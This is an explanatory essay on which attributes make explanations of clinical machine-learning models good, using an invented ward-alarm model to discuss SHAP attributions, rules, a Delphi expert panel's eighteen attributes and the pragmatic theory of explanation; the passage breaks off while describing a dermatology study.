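# Good explanations for clinical machine-learning models: which attributes are essential, which are desirable, and why

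## What it means to explain a clinical model

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that turns a patient's data into a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation. An explanation is information that accompanies the model's output and helps a particular user understand how the model works or why it gave that output. Researchers in medicine, computer science, psychology and law have proposed many attributes that explanations should have, such as being understandable, matching what the model actually does, giving causes, and being short enough to read in the few minutes a doctor has. No explanation is likely to have them all, and some of them conflict, since a fuller explanation takes longer to read. We therefore need to decide which attributes are essential and which are only desirable.

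Warning systems for hospital wards are a typical use of these models. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 284,302 adult admissions at the University of Chicago to estimate how likely a ward patient is to die or need intensive care within the next 24 hours. Its inputs, called features, are 55 vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, many of them measured repeatedly during the stay. Other hospital models predict delirium, malnutrition, sepsis or the return of lung cancer, and *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of these among the 16 studies it reviews.

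People want explanations of a clinical model for different reasons. Van Dort and colleagues found that clinicians mostly use them to check the model's output, and would also like information they can act on. According to *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, patients and doctors want to understand the tool's usefulness, risks and benefits, including where its data came from and how uncertain it is. Developers can use explanations to find faults. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a team can discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial. Regulators want explanations too, but the law is vague about what would satisfy them. *The Right to Explanation in AI* therefore turns to policy documents, including four principles from the US standards agency NIST: a system should give the reasoning behind a decision, make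 sure the recipient understands it, describe accurately how it reached its conclusion, and state the limits of what it knows.

Some researchers doubt that medicine needs explanations of its models. They argue that doctors prescribe drugs that have worked in trials even when nobody knows the mechanism, and that a model that passes a trial deserves the same treatment. Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can both test a model thoroughly and explain it, which seems right. The objection does have force against anyone who offers an explanation in place of a trial, but a good average result in a trial doesn't show whether a particular patient's alarm has a sensible basis.

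### An invented ward patient

Suppose a much smaller ward model with three features. Respiratory rate is the number of breaths per minute. Delivered oxygen is the percentage of oxygen in what the patient breathes in, and 21% is ordinary room air. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when a patient is seriously ill. The model computes

log-odds = −4 + 0.10 × (respiratory rate − 16) + 0.05 × (delivered oxygen % − 21) + 0.5 × (lactate − 1)

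where the odds are the risk of death or intensive-care transfer within 24 hours divided by the chance of escaping both, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To get back to a risk, one computes 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient with a rate of 16, room air and a lactate of 1 has log-odds of −4, which is a risk of 1.8%. The patient in question has a rate of 26, oxygen at 40% and a lactate of 3. Her log-odds are −1.05 and her risk is about 26%. The alarm sounds at 20%, so it sounds for her.

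Anyone who can multiply can check this model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, say that a simple model is its own best explanation because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. Researchers call such models interpretable, or white-box. Nobody can read the neural network of Brown and colleagues in this way, so they had to use separate software after training to produce what are usually called post-hoc explanations. These explanations simplify the model and can misrepresent it. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has developers confirm that such tools will not give a full picture of an opaque model, and that they have told users so. Cinà and colleagues advise using a white-box model whenever possible, and cite a stroke model that was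 as easy to read as a conventional clinical score and matched the most accurate algorithms.

Explanations also differ in whether they cover the whole model ("global") or one prediction ("local"). The formula's weights are a global explanation, since each extra breath per minute adds 0.10 to the log-odds for every patient. A local explanation is that this patient's ten extra breaths per minute added 1.0. A regulator who wants to know whether the model treats oxygen sensibly needs the weights, while the nurse at the bedside mostly needs to know how much the patient's breathing added.

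Critics of explainable AI have argued that only explanations of the whole model are useful, because a user cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense. Cinà and colleagues think this holds mainly for images. A clinician can interpret a lactate of 3 on its own, but if software highlights the region of a kidney in a scan, the clinician still doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney there or something spurious.

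### Attributions and rules

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. For the ward patient the sums are short.

| Feature | Reference value | Patient's value | Weight | Attribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 16 | 26 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Delivered oxygen (%) | 21 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Lactate | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The three attributions add up to 2.95, the difference between −4 and −1.05. They explain the model's output but don't show whether lowering her lactate would help the patient, which depends on cause and effect in her body.

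The attributions also depend on the reference patient. For a model like this one, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's attribution as its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. If the average rate on the ward were 20 rather than 16, her breathing rate would get 0.6 instead of 1.0, and the explanation would compare her with a typical ward patient instead of a healthy one. A carelessly chosen reference can make the attributions meaningless. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that includes gender to compare a man with a reference in which every feature is zero. His gender contributed nothing when zero stood for male and −10 when it stood for female, although the model and the man were the same.

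So far each feature's contribution has not depended on the others. A model with this property is additive, and most modern models are not. Even the ward formula is additive only for the log-odds. For the risk itself, a feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are changed. If we start with the reference patient and raise the respiratory rate first, the risk rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, or 2.9 percentage points. If we raise it last, after changing oxygen and lactate, the risk rises from 11.4% to 25.9%, or 14.5 points.

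SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is now the best-known form of attribution. It starts from the reference prediction, puts in the patient's features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. Three features have six orders, and the averages are 8.2 points for respiratory rate, 7.8 for oxygen and 8.2 for lactate, which together make up the rise of 24 points. The method is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint profit among the people who earned it. Chen and colleagues compare it to a company that pays each employee the average difference their presence makes to the day's profit, over all the groups of colleagues who might have turned up.

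Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software substitutes values from other patients and averages the predictions. The number of combinations of features doubles with each added feature, so 55 features have about 36 quadrillion combinations. Programs therefore sample the combinations or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's way of dividing the credit is the only one with three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result holds only once somebody has decided what a missing feature means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how this choice affects the attributions for a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature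 gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0). Both are correct answers to different questions, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Attributions also depend on which output is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that in models of this type, a feature's attribution doesn't depend on the other features when the output is log-odds, but does when the output is risk or a yes-or-no decision. The effect is large near a cut-off. With a lactate of 2.4, the ward patient's risk would be 20.6%, the alarm would sound, and each of the three features would get a third of the attribution for the alarm. With a lactate of 2.3, the risk would be 19.8%, the alarm would not sound, and all three would get zero. On the log-odds scale, lactate's attribution would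 fall only from 0.70 to 0.65.

A rule is another form of explanation. It states conditions that this patient meets and that are enough for the output:

IF respiratory rate is at least 24 AND delivered oxygen is at least 40% AND lactate is at least 3, THEN the alarm sounds.

Any patient who meets these conditions has a risk of at least 22%. The rule needs all three, because with any one feature back at its reference value this patient's risk would be about 12% or less. In larger models a rule can leave most features out. One that Brown and colleagues showed to clinicians had four conditions, on lactate, oxygen, respiratory rate and heart rate, and as long as these held, changes to the other features were unlikely to take the patient out of the 5% at highest risk. A rule makes the conditions for the alarm plain but gives no idea which feature weighed most. An attribution has the opposite strength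 and weakness. (Brown and colleagues also tested counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the inputs would have changed the output.)

### A definition of explanation

Attributions and rules look very different, so it may be unclear what makes both of them explanations. In *Explainable AI*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) put this question to a panel of clinicians, AI developers and theorists of explanation in two rounds of questionnaires.

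In the first round, the researchers asked the panel to rate fragments of published definitions. The fragments covered what sort of thing an explanation is, what explaining aims at, and what the explanation is for. Many of the experts found this hard, and by far the most common complaint was that the exercise wrongly assumed a single definition. They objected that what counts as an explanation depends on who needs it and why. This is plausible for the ward alarm, since a developer looking for a bug could use all the model's weights but a nurse with a deteriorating patient could not.

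In the second round, the researchers defined an explanation much more loosely, as an output that helps the user achieve their purpose, whoever the user and whatever the purpose. Of the panel, 69% rated their agreement at 5 or 6 on a 7-point scale, but the comments were more critical. One expert noted that the definition didn't distinguish an explanation from a prediction. The figure of 26% alone, for example, is an output that helps a nurse decide whom to see first. Others wanted the definition to mention where the output comes from, or to focus more on what the AI did and less on what the user does next.

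Kyrimi and colleagues built their final definition from these comments. Here it is part by part, with the ward alarm as the example.

| Part of the definition | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | something added to the model | a panel beside the risk score |
| intended to assist | it makes a complex model easier to understand | three contributions in place of a calculation |
| a user | the type of person operating the model | the nurse who gets the alarm |
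| with insights | information that suits this user | named vital signs and blood results |
| relevant to the function of an AI/ML model | how the model works | it adds up weighted measurements |
| designed for a specific purpose | the job its designers gave the model | warning of death or intensive-care transfer |
| and the reason for | why the model produced this result | breathing, oxygen and lactate all raised the log-odds |
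| this particular output | the prediction or recommendation at hand | the risk of 26% |

The panel never rated this wording, since the researchers wrote it after the last round. It fixes the fault in the looser version, because an output of 26% cannot count as a reason for itself. However, its "specific purpose" is the model's purpose, whereas in the first round the experts had insisted on the purpose of the person asking. Taken literally, the "and" also requires an explanation to cover both how the model works and why it gave this output. An attribution alone covers only the second, yet people still call it an explanation. Lastly, the tool need only be *intended* to assist, so a confusing or misleading explanation still fits the definition, and the attributes are needed to tell good explanations from bad ones.

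### Three meanings of "essential"

Calling an attribute essential can mean that no explanation is good without it. One good explanation that lacks the attribute would refute that claim. Understandability easily passes this test, since attributions in log-odds are useless to a nurse who has never heard of log-odds. Interactivity fails, because an experienced nurse may need only three numbers on a printed sheet.

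Calling an attribute essential can also mean that experts rate it highly. Kyrimi and colleagues label an attribute "important and critical" if at least 80% of the panel rated it 5 or more out of 7. These ratings measure opinion. Clinicians' opinions are worth having because they know their own work, but an explanation could still be good without an attribute they rate highly.

Finally, it can mean that clinicians make better decisions when the explanation has the attribute. Only an experiment that compares their decisions with and without the attribute can establish this, and self-reports are a poor substitute. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the 39 nurses and physicians agreed more strongly that attributions had improved their understanding of the model than that rules had (0.74 against 0.52, on a scale from −2 to +2). But Brown and colleagues warn that such self-reports do not always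 match objective measures, and that explanations have led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this danger the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust incorrect advice.

Suppose someone entered the ward patient's oxygen wrongly and she is actually breathing room air. Her risk is then 12% and the alarm is false. The attribution of 0.95 for oxygen still accurately describes what the model did with the number it received. Seeing that attribution might lead the nurse to check the mask, or it might make the alarm more convincing. Someone has to observe what nurses do to find out which.

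## How a panel of experts sorted eighteen attributes

The experts struggled to define an explanation but had less trouble rating what makes one good. Kyrimi and colleagues collected attributes from published papers and put them to the panel in a Delphi study, which surveys experts in rounds and uses earlier answers to shape later questions. Eighteen attributes remained at the end, nine rated as essential and nine as desirable.

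### The search and the panel

The researchers did a scoping review, which is quicker and less exhaustive than a formal literature review. They searched six databases, including PubMed and Scopus, for papers that mentioned explainable AI together with a word such as "definition", "criteria" or "attribute". They found 1,052 papers in English from 2018 onwards, the year the EU's data protection law took effect. After removing duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria, they reviewed 61, about half of which contained a definition or a list of attributes. The review produced 21 attributes for the panel to rate.

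The researchers invited 135 people, and 39 took part. Some of those invited were experts the researchers recommended, and others had written papers found in the search. The researchers also published an open call and considered everyone who responded. The panel had about as many clinicians as developers, and fewer theorists, a group meant for people such as psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Most members had worked on explainable AI for two to six years.

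In the first round, 25 people rated the importance of 21 attributes from 1 to 7. An attribute advanced to the second round if more than 70% of them gave it at least a 5. Seventeen attributes did, and the panel proposed one more. In the second round, 32 people rated these eighteen, and the researchers set the thresholds at 80% for essential attributes and 60% for desirable ones. They would have labelled anything below 60% "not important", but every attribute reached that threshold.

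Experts in a Delphi study normally return for the second round and reconsider their answers. Here only 18 people took part in both rounds, and 14 of the 32 second-round raters were new, so ratings could change because the panel had changed. Three attributes (evaluative, time-aware and counterfactual) scored 66% in the second round. Only one attribute was added after the first round, so at least two of these three had passed the 70% threshold in the first round and would have failed it in the second. The four attributes that failed in the first round might have improved just as much, but they were not rated again.

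### The eighteen attributes

The table gives the percentage of second-round raters who scored each attribute 5 or more, and the corresponding number out of 32. The desirable attributes are listed in descending order, with "Selected" first, above two attributes at 75%. This implies that the figure for "Selected" is 75% or 78%.

| Attribute | Rated 5 to 7 | Definition: the explanation ... |
|---|---|---|
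| **Essential** | | |
| Purpose-aware | 97% (31) | suits the purpose it serves, such as improving the model or informing a patient about treatment |
| Understandable | 94% (30) | is clear to its users |
| Informative | 94% (30) | gives the information that is necessary and sufficient to close the user's gap in knowledge |
| User-aware | 91% (29) | suits the user's needs and abilities |
| Domain-aware | 91% (29) | uses the relevant terms of the field |
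| Open about uncertainty | 91% (29) | includes how certain the prediction is |
| Context-aware | 88% (28) | is relevant to the decision at hand, for example to improving the patient's outcome |
| Faithful | 84% (27) | accurately matches what the model does with its inputs |
| Objective | 81% (26) | leaves as little as possible to the user's subjective interpretation |
| **Desirable** | | |
| Selected | 75% or 78% (24 or 25) | is specific and leaves out part of the complete cause |
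| Robust | 75% (24) | withstands small changes to the input that do not change the output |
| Interactive | 75% (24) | comes as part of a conversation and adapts to the user |
| Causal | 72% (23) | gives relevant causal information |
| Transparent | 72% (23) | helps the user understand the model's logic and possibly notice that it is wrong |
| Contrastive | 72% (23) | answers "Why x and not y?" |
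| Evaluative | 66% (21) | presents evidence for and against human judgements, and the trade-offs between options |
| Time-aware | 66% (21) | suits the time the user has for it |
| Counterfactual | 66% (21) | answers "What would happen if?" |

Most of the essential attributes are general aims that hardly anyone would oppose, such as being clear and suited to the user. The desirable attributes are more often specific ways of explaining, and some may be ways to achieve the essential ones. For example, if a nurse wants to know why the alarm sounded for one patient and not another, an explanation has to be contrastive to be informative. The lower rating for "contrastive" than for "informative" therefore doesn't mean designers can ignore contrast.

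The definitions also overlap. An interactive explanation has to adapt to the user, which is nearly what "user-aware" means, yet 91% of the panel rated "user-aware" at least 5 and only 75% rated "interactive" that highly. Presumably some panelists objected to the other requirement in the definition of "interactive", conversation, but a single rating covering both requirements cannot confirm this.

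Kyrimi and colleagues point out that other researchers have proposed all nine essential attributes under various names, such as "fidelity" for faithful. This is weak support for the ratings, because Kyrimi's team took its list of attributes from that literature.

### What the list owes to Miller

Several of the desirable attributes go back to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that the computer scientist Tim Miller first circulated in 2017. Miller had read more than 250 papers, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. He thought researchers in explainable AI relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

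Miller concluded that people's questions are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. He also found that explanations are selective. An event has many causes, but people mention one or two and don't expect to hear the rest. Explaining is also social, because people fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes. The panel's list includes all three as "contrastive", "selected" and "interactive". Its definition of "interactive" repeats Miller's description of an explanation as "a transfer of knowledge, presented as part of a conversation or interaction".

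All three attributes fell short of 80%, although considerable research supports them. Kyrimi and colleagues complain that many published lists of attributes rest only on other papers or on the experience of whoever wrote them. But most of the research Miller reviewed was about everyday explanations between people. A clinician reading a risk score may have different needs, so the panel was not necessarily wrong to rate these attributes lower.

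Miller also found that people get more from hearing about causes than about probabilities, whereas the panel gave openness about uncertainty 91% and causality 72%. These findings are compatible because Miller was concerned with what counts as a good reason for an event, while the panel rated information about how far to rely on a prediction. "Most patients who breathe this fast deteriorate" is a poor answer to a nurse who wants to know what is wrong with this patient, but the nurse may still need to know how far to rely on the model's figure of 26%.

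### Why nine attributes fell short

One of the two reasons Kyrimi and colleagues recorded for the lower ratings was that an attribute's importance depends on the circumstances. They gave this reason for "interactive", "selected" and "time-aware", which might be critical in some settings but not for every user, and also for "causal", "contrastive" and "counterfactual".

The other reason was that panel members thought causal, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are not always feasible, especially when the model itself is not causal. Many of the developers said this, particularly about causal explanations.

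The paper gives no reason for how the panel sorted "robust" or "transparent". On "evaluative", it reports one panel member's remark that models which give information differ from models which make judgements. A model that only estimates a risk, like the ward alarm, leaves the harder judgement to the clinician and is simpler to explain. A model that recommends a treatment is unlikely to allow for every situation, and clinicians may often have good reasons outside its scope to disagree with it.

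If an attribute matters only in some circumstances, that is a fair reason to deny that every good explanation needs it, as with interactivity and the nurse's printed sheet. The reason is less convincing for time-awareness, because an explanation that suits the user's time can be long when she has an hour and short when she has a minute, so the attribute applies in both cases. At least eight people gave "user-aware" a 5 or more and "time-aware" less than 5. They may have felt that a user's needs already include her time, or that time is rarely the main problem.

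The panel was asked how important each attribute is, so difficulty was a poor reason for a low rating. A developer who gave "causal" a 3 because causal explanations are hard to produce was rating practicality instead. Kyrimi and colleagues concluded from these comments that causality should count as critical whenever it can be achieved, although the panel never rated that claim. Nine people rated "causal" below 5, and we don't know how many did so because of difficulty. If three of them did and would otherwise have given it a 5, "causal" would have been rated essential.

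### Choosing between two explanations

In the second round the panel also looked at two medical cases, each with two explanations that differed in complexity and content. Panelists chose the explanation they preferred and picked their reasons from the list of attributes they had just rated. In the first case 88% chose explanation B, and in the second 72% did. In both cases B was the more understandable and informative explanation. The panel also stressed in its feedback that an explanation should show how confident the model is in its prediction.

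These choices agree with the ratings but are not strong independent evidence for them. The panel had just been thinking about the attributes, and the form offered the same words as reasons. The two explanations also differed in several ways, so the preference for B doesn't show how much any single attribute contributed. The study did not test whether B led to better decisions.

In their comments on the cases, panel members frequently asked for more interactive explanations that would let a user request more information or ask a specific "what if" question. This is surprising because "interactive" had missed the 80% bar by two people and "counterfactual" was among the three lowest-rated attributes. Panel members may have wanted to question the explanation in front of them without thinking that every explanation must allow it. They may also have underrated interactivity when they read a one-line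 definition, and noticed its absence only when they had a real explanation to work with. In that case, the ratings of the other unfamiliar attributes may be too low as well.

The panel also asked for three things that were not among the eighteen attributes. They wanted explanations to be more visual, to suggest possible actions, and to describe the data used to train the model and the patients it was meant for. Panel members also commented that explanations should take account of the reader's language, literacy and any sensory limitations.

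### How much the bars can bear

With 32 raters, each person accounts for about 3 percentage points. "Objective" was classed as essential because 26 people rated it at least 5. If one of them had rated it 4, it would have scored 78% and been classed as desirable. Twenty-three people rated "causal" at least 5, but it needed 26 to be essential.

If the 32 panelists were a random sample of a wider population of experts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 84% for "causal" and from about 65% to 91% for "objective". The intervals overlap for most of their length and both include the 80% threshold, so the study can't show whether either attribute would fall above or below it in that population. The real uncertainty is greater because the panelists were volunteers, not a random sample.

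The same people rated both objectivity and causality, so the two can be compared more directly by looking at those who gave one at least a 5 and the other less than 5. In the case most favourable to "objective", there were only three such people, and all three preferred it. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time, so even this would be poor evidence that experts in general think objectivity matters more than causality.

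The top and bottom of the list are easier to tell apart. Thirty-one people gave "purpose-aware" a 5 or more, and 21 gave "counterfactual" a 5 or more. At least ten people must therefore have scored "purpose-aware" that high but not "counterfactual", and at most one can have done the reverse. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The panel clearly thought that fitting an explanation to its purpose was more important than answering "what if" questions, but it is unclear whether it thought objectivity was more important than causality or contrast.

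Counting everyone who gives at least a 5 also hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 26 people give an attribute a 5 and the other six give it a 4. It counts as essential, with an average of 4.8. If 25 people give another attribute a 7 and the other seven give it a 4, it is only desirable, even though its average is 6.3. The cutoffs depend on how many people think an attribute is at least fairly important, a weaker standard than the study's label of "important and critical" suggests.

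### Who was on the panel

The study design did not include patients. The researchers invited 17 regulators, but none replied. According to the *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, regulators need proof that a system is safe and the details behind its decisions. Most patients have little interest in technical details but want a meaningful account, in human terms, of how a decision about their health was made. Regulators may well have rated "transparent" and "robust" higher than the panel did, and patients may well have cared less about the terms of the medical field.

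The panel was also too small for the researchers to compare the ratings of its three groups, which matters most for causality. Suppose, hypothetically, that the second round had 13 clinicians, 13 developers and 6 theorists. The 23 people who gave "causal" at least a 5 could have been 12 of the clinicians, 6 of the developers and 5 of the theorists. The clinicians, who use explanations, would then find causality essential, but fewer than half of the developers, who have to build them, would rate it that highly. Support spread evenly across the groups would give the same 72%. The developers' comments about difficulty make an uneven split plausible but don't establish it.

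The panel was also not entirely independent of the researchers. The study names an expert group of 33 people, presumably drawn from the panel, and the bibliography dblp lists all of them, including Miller, as co-authors of the version published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025. At least eight work at Queen Mary University of London, as do four of the six researchers who led the study. The university's *Explainable AI to ensure trust in clinical Decision Support Systems* describes the wider project, a five-year fellowship under Kyrimi that also develops methods for producing causal explanations. People who already shared ideas about explanation may have agreed with each other more than strangers would, though this doesn't make the ratings wrong.

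### Other lists

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist for people who develop, evaluate or review explanations for clinical AI. The items are based on a qualitative study at the Australian e-Health Research Centre and on recent papers, and they overlap only partly with the panel's list.

| Subject | Panel of Kyrimi and colleagues | CLIX-M |
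|---|---|---|
| Purpose | essential | developers state it |
| Relevance to the clinical field | essential | clinicians rate it on a 4-point scale |
| Accuracy | a match with the model, essential | a match with the known right answer, where there is one |
| Certainty | of the prediction, essential | of the explanation |
| Stability | desirable, as "robust" | developers measure whether explanations agree when the method or settings change |
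| Causality | desirable | developers discuss it |
| Agreement with clinicians' reasoning | not on the list | clinicians rate it |
| Usefulness for action | not on the list | clinicians rate it |
| Contrast and interaction | desirable | no item of their own |

Usefulness for action is the most telling difference, because the panel also asked for it once they had seen real explanations. Length of stay is one example. A long hospital stay generally means a higher risk of deterioration, but clinicians cannot do anything about the days already spent there. Brankovic and colleagues therefore recommend that dashboards mainly show highly relevant features that clinicians can act on. This could conflict with the panel's demand for faithfulness. If length of stay contributed heavily to a patient's risk and the dashboard left it out, the explanation would mislead the clinician about why the alarm sounded.

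An explanation that agrees with clinicians' reasoning can hide a model's faults. Brankovic and colleagues include agreement as an attribute because explanations that match how clinicians think increase their trust. But when a model reaches its output for bad reasons, a faithful explanation should look wrong to a clinician.

CLIX-M requires developers only to discuss causal validity in their papers. If their method can capture causal relationships, they describe how they checked this. If it can't, they can satisfy the item by saying so. The requirement is this light although Brankovic and colleagues write that popular methods such as SHAP show correlations between features and outcomes and do not establish causes, and that such explanations cannot reliably guide decisions in intensive care, where vital signs are closely interrelated. For urgent decisions, they accept that faster, non-causal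 explanations may help, as long as people use them cautiously.

Another, stricter CLIX-M item is that developers should state explicitly that non-causal explanations cannot guide the choice of an intervention, such as treating the ward patient's lactate. In CLIX-M, the importance of causality therefore depends on what the clinician wants to do with the explanation, and a single rating from 1 to 7 cannot show this dependence.

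The consensus behind CLIX-M is no stronger than the one behind the panel's list. Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and have not yet done the Delphi study they plan. They also acknowledge that its items can conflict, since details about uncertainty may overload a clinician who is short of time. Two of the panel's essential attributes, understandability and openness about uncertainty, could conflict in the same way.

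In *Evaluating Explainability*, which does not represent agency policy, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a much shorter list for medical imaging. They evaluate explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. Fidelity is the same as the panel's "faithful", and consistency is close to its "robust". The panel rated "robust" below "faithful", but the researchers test consistency before fidelity. Testing consistency first doesn't necessarily mean it matters more, since there is little point in checking whether an explanation is faithful if it changes every time the software runs on the same scan.

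## Essential attributes of fit: purpose, user, domain and context

Four of the nine essential attributes are about whether an explanation fits the situation in which someone uses it. Kyrimi and colleagues group them under "focus", meaning that an explanation should suit its purpose (97%), its user (91%), the terms of the field, or domain (91%), and the decision at hand, or context (88%). This meaning of "context" is narrower than the ordinary one, which would also include the time of day and how busy the ward is.

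The definitions are hard to tell apart. The study's two examples of purpose, a developer improving the AI and a patient asking about treatment, don't isolate purpose because they also differ in user. In the ward alarm example, we can change one attribute at a time.

### Changing one thing at a time

A night-shift nurse hears the alarm for the patient whose risk is 26%. She wants to check that the alarm is well founded and must decide whether to call the physician on duty. A short list of reasons is enough for her: the patient is breathing fast, needs extra oxygen and has a raised lactate, and each of these added about the same amount to the log-odds.

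If only the user changes, and the alarm goes straight to a physician who has the same aim and must decide whether to come to the bedside, the list can stay almost the same. The physician won't need a note that a lactate of 3 is high, though a newly qualified nurse may.

The same user can need different explanations for different purposes. A developer looking for a fault needs the weights, the exact values the model received and the time of each measurement, so that she can recompute the log-odds of −1.05 and notice, for example, that the oxygen reading is six hours old. When she presents the model to a hospital that might buy it, these details are of little use, and she needs to show how the model behaves across patients in general.

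The decision can change too. At night the physician must decide whether this patient belongs in intensive care, and a comparison with a healthy reference patient helps. On the morning round the same physician must decide whether the treatment since yesterday evening has been enough, and a comparison with the patient's own earlier values is more useful. Suppose that in the evening her respiratory rate was 22, her oxygen 30% and her lactate 3, giving a risk of about 12%, and that this morning her values are the same as when the alarm sounded. Her log-odds have risen by 0.9 since the evening, 0.4 from breathing and 0.5 from oxygen. Both explanations are accurate, although lactate had a third of the credit in the night-time explanation and has none in the morning one.

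The model is for hospital wards, so its domain is fixed, and an explanation can only use the field's terms ("delivered oxygen 40%") or ignore them ("feature 2 = 40"). Using them doesn't guarantee that an expert will understand. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) gives the example of a program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. If the prediction depends on a view of the turn-off leading to the junction, we can see why, and can guess that roadworks might make the program unreliable. If it depends on a view of a car park in another part of the city, we know what the camera shows but not why it matters.

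Finally, the patient's daughter asks why everyone is suddenly worried. "Raised lactate" is the correct term, but she doesn't know what it means, so an explanation that suits the domain does not suit the user. She can also get a good explanation even though she has no decision to make. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) argue in *Black box medicine and transparency* that understanding their condition may matter to patients even when there is no effective treatment and the diagnosis is little help in predicting the future. Relevance to a decision is therefore not essential to every good explanation, although 88% of the panel rated it 5 or more.

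### Four attributes or one?

The daughter's case shows that an explanation can have one of these attributes and lack another, so the four are distinct, but they overlap considerably. If a user's "needs" include her reason for asking and the decision she faces, then "user-aware" already covers "purpose-aware" and "context-aware". Domain-awareness also depends on the user, because the field's terms only help someone who knows them. All four could be reduced to the requirement that the explanation help the user do what she is trying to do. Designers may still want to consider each attribute separately, because they can fit an explanation to the right user but the wrong decision, for example by showing the physician the night-time explanation on the morning round.

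We can't tell from the ratings whether the panelists saw purpose, user, domain and context as one attribute or four. Of the 32 raters, 31, 29, 29 and 28 gave these attributes at least a 5, so at least 21 must have rated all four that highly. We would expect such agreement whether they thought they were rating one good idea four times or four different good ideas. If the four are one idea, the panel's list of essential attributes shrinks from nine to six.

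### The pragmatic theory of explanation

Some philosophers think fit is what makes an explanation good. Ordish and colleagues quote Bas van Fraassen, who held that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context. An explanation answers a question, and people ask for different information in different contexts. Ordish and colleagues do not commit to this as a theory of all explanation, but they accept that explanations of medical AI should be judged by the context in which people want them.

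Nyrup and Robinson apply the theory to medical AI. They treat explaining as a way of communicating that aims to give an audience understanding, and they define understanding as the ability to draw the right inferences. A person who has memorised a textbook on computers but can't work out that a broken disk stopped the machine does not understand computers. Similarly, a nurse who can repeat the three contributions to the alarm but doesn't realise that a wrong oxygen reading could have caused it has not understood the alarm.

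They define a model or prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences needed for the purposes that matter in the conversation. How explainable a model is therefore can't be judged without specifying an audience and a purpose.

Nyrup and Robinson test this on a Beijing military hospital's model, which predicts from brain scans and a few clinical details whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months. The model is a weighted sum of nine features, and it was right for 88% of patients in data that included a second hospital. Its developers called it interpretable, and Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is for neuroscientists, because the features are recognisable brain regions and connections that researchers can compare with earlier studies.

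The same information is insufficient for physicians who must decide whether to use the model at a hospital with different patients. Activity in one of the brain networks also varies with depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty. Nobody knows whether the model's correlations would hold where these are more common, and its nine weights don't show this. The weights also don't show whether a blood test and the scan reflect the same process in the body. A physician who wants to combine the test with the model's prediction needs to know this, because if they do, their agreement adds little.

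One objection is that the theory would let any pleasing story count as a good explanation. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an astrological account might be a good explanation if the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness. But they reply that this is almost never the only purpose. Relatives usually want a story that is also true, and medical ethics requires doctors to be truthful with them. Anyone who still defends the astrological explanation must defend making a coherent story the only purpose, and Nyrup and Robinson think the purpose is the right thing to argue about.

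This reply deals with astrology, but only by moving the requirement of truth from the definition of a good explanation to the choice of purposes, and the theory is deliberately neutral about that choice. The theory does offer some protection against flattery, because the purposes are those of the people judging the explanation, which may differ from what the audience wants. For example, a tired nurse may want reassurance while the hospital wants her to catch false alarms. The panel's phrase "the user's needs" could mean either. However, the panel also rated faithfulness as essential, so fit alone cannot meet its standards. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that the quality of an explanation depends both on technical properties such as faithfulness and on people's goals, tools and contexts.

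### The same explanation for lay people and physicians

A fluent paragraph from a language model is a more realistic worry than astrology. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such text on two very different groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model's answers were right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

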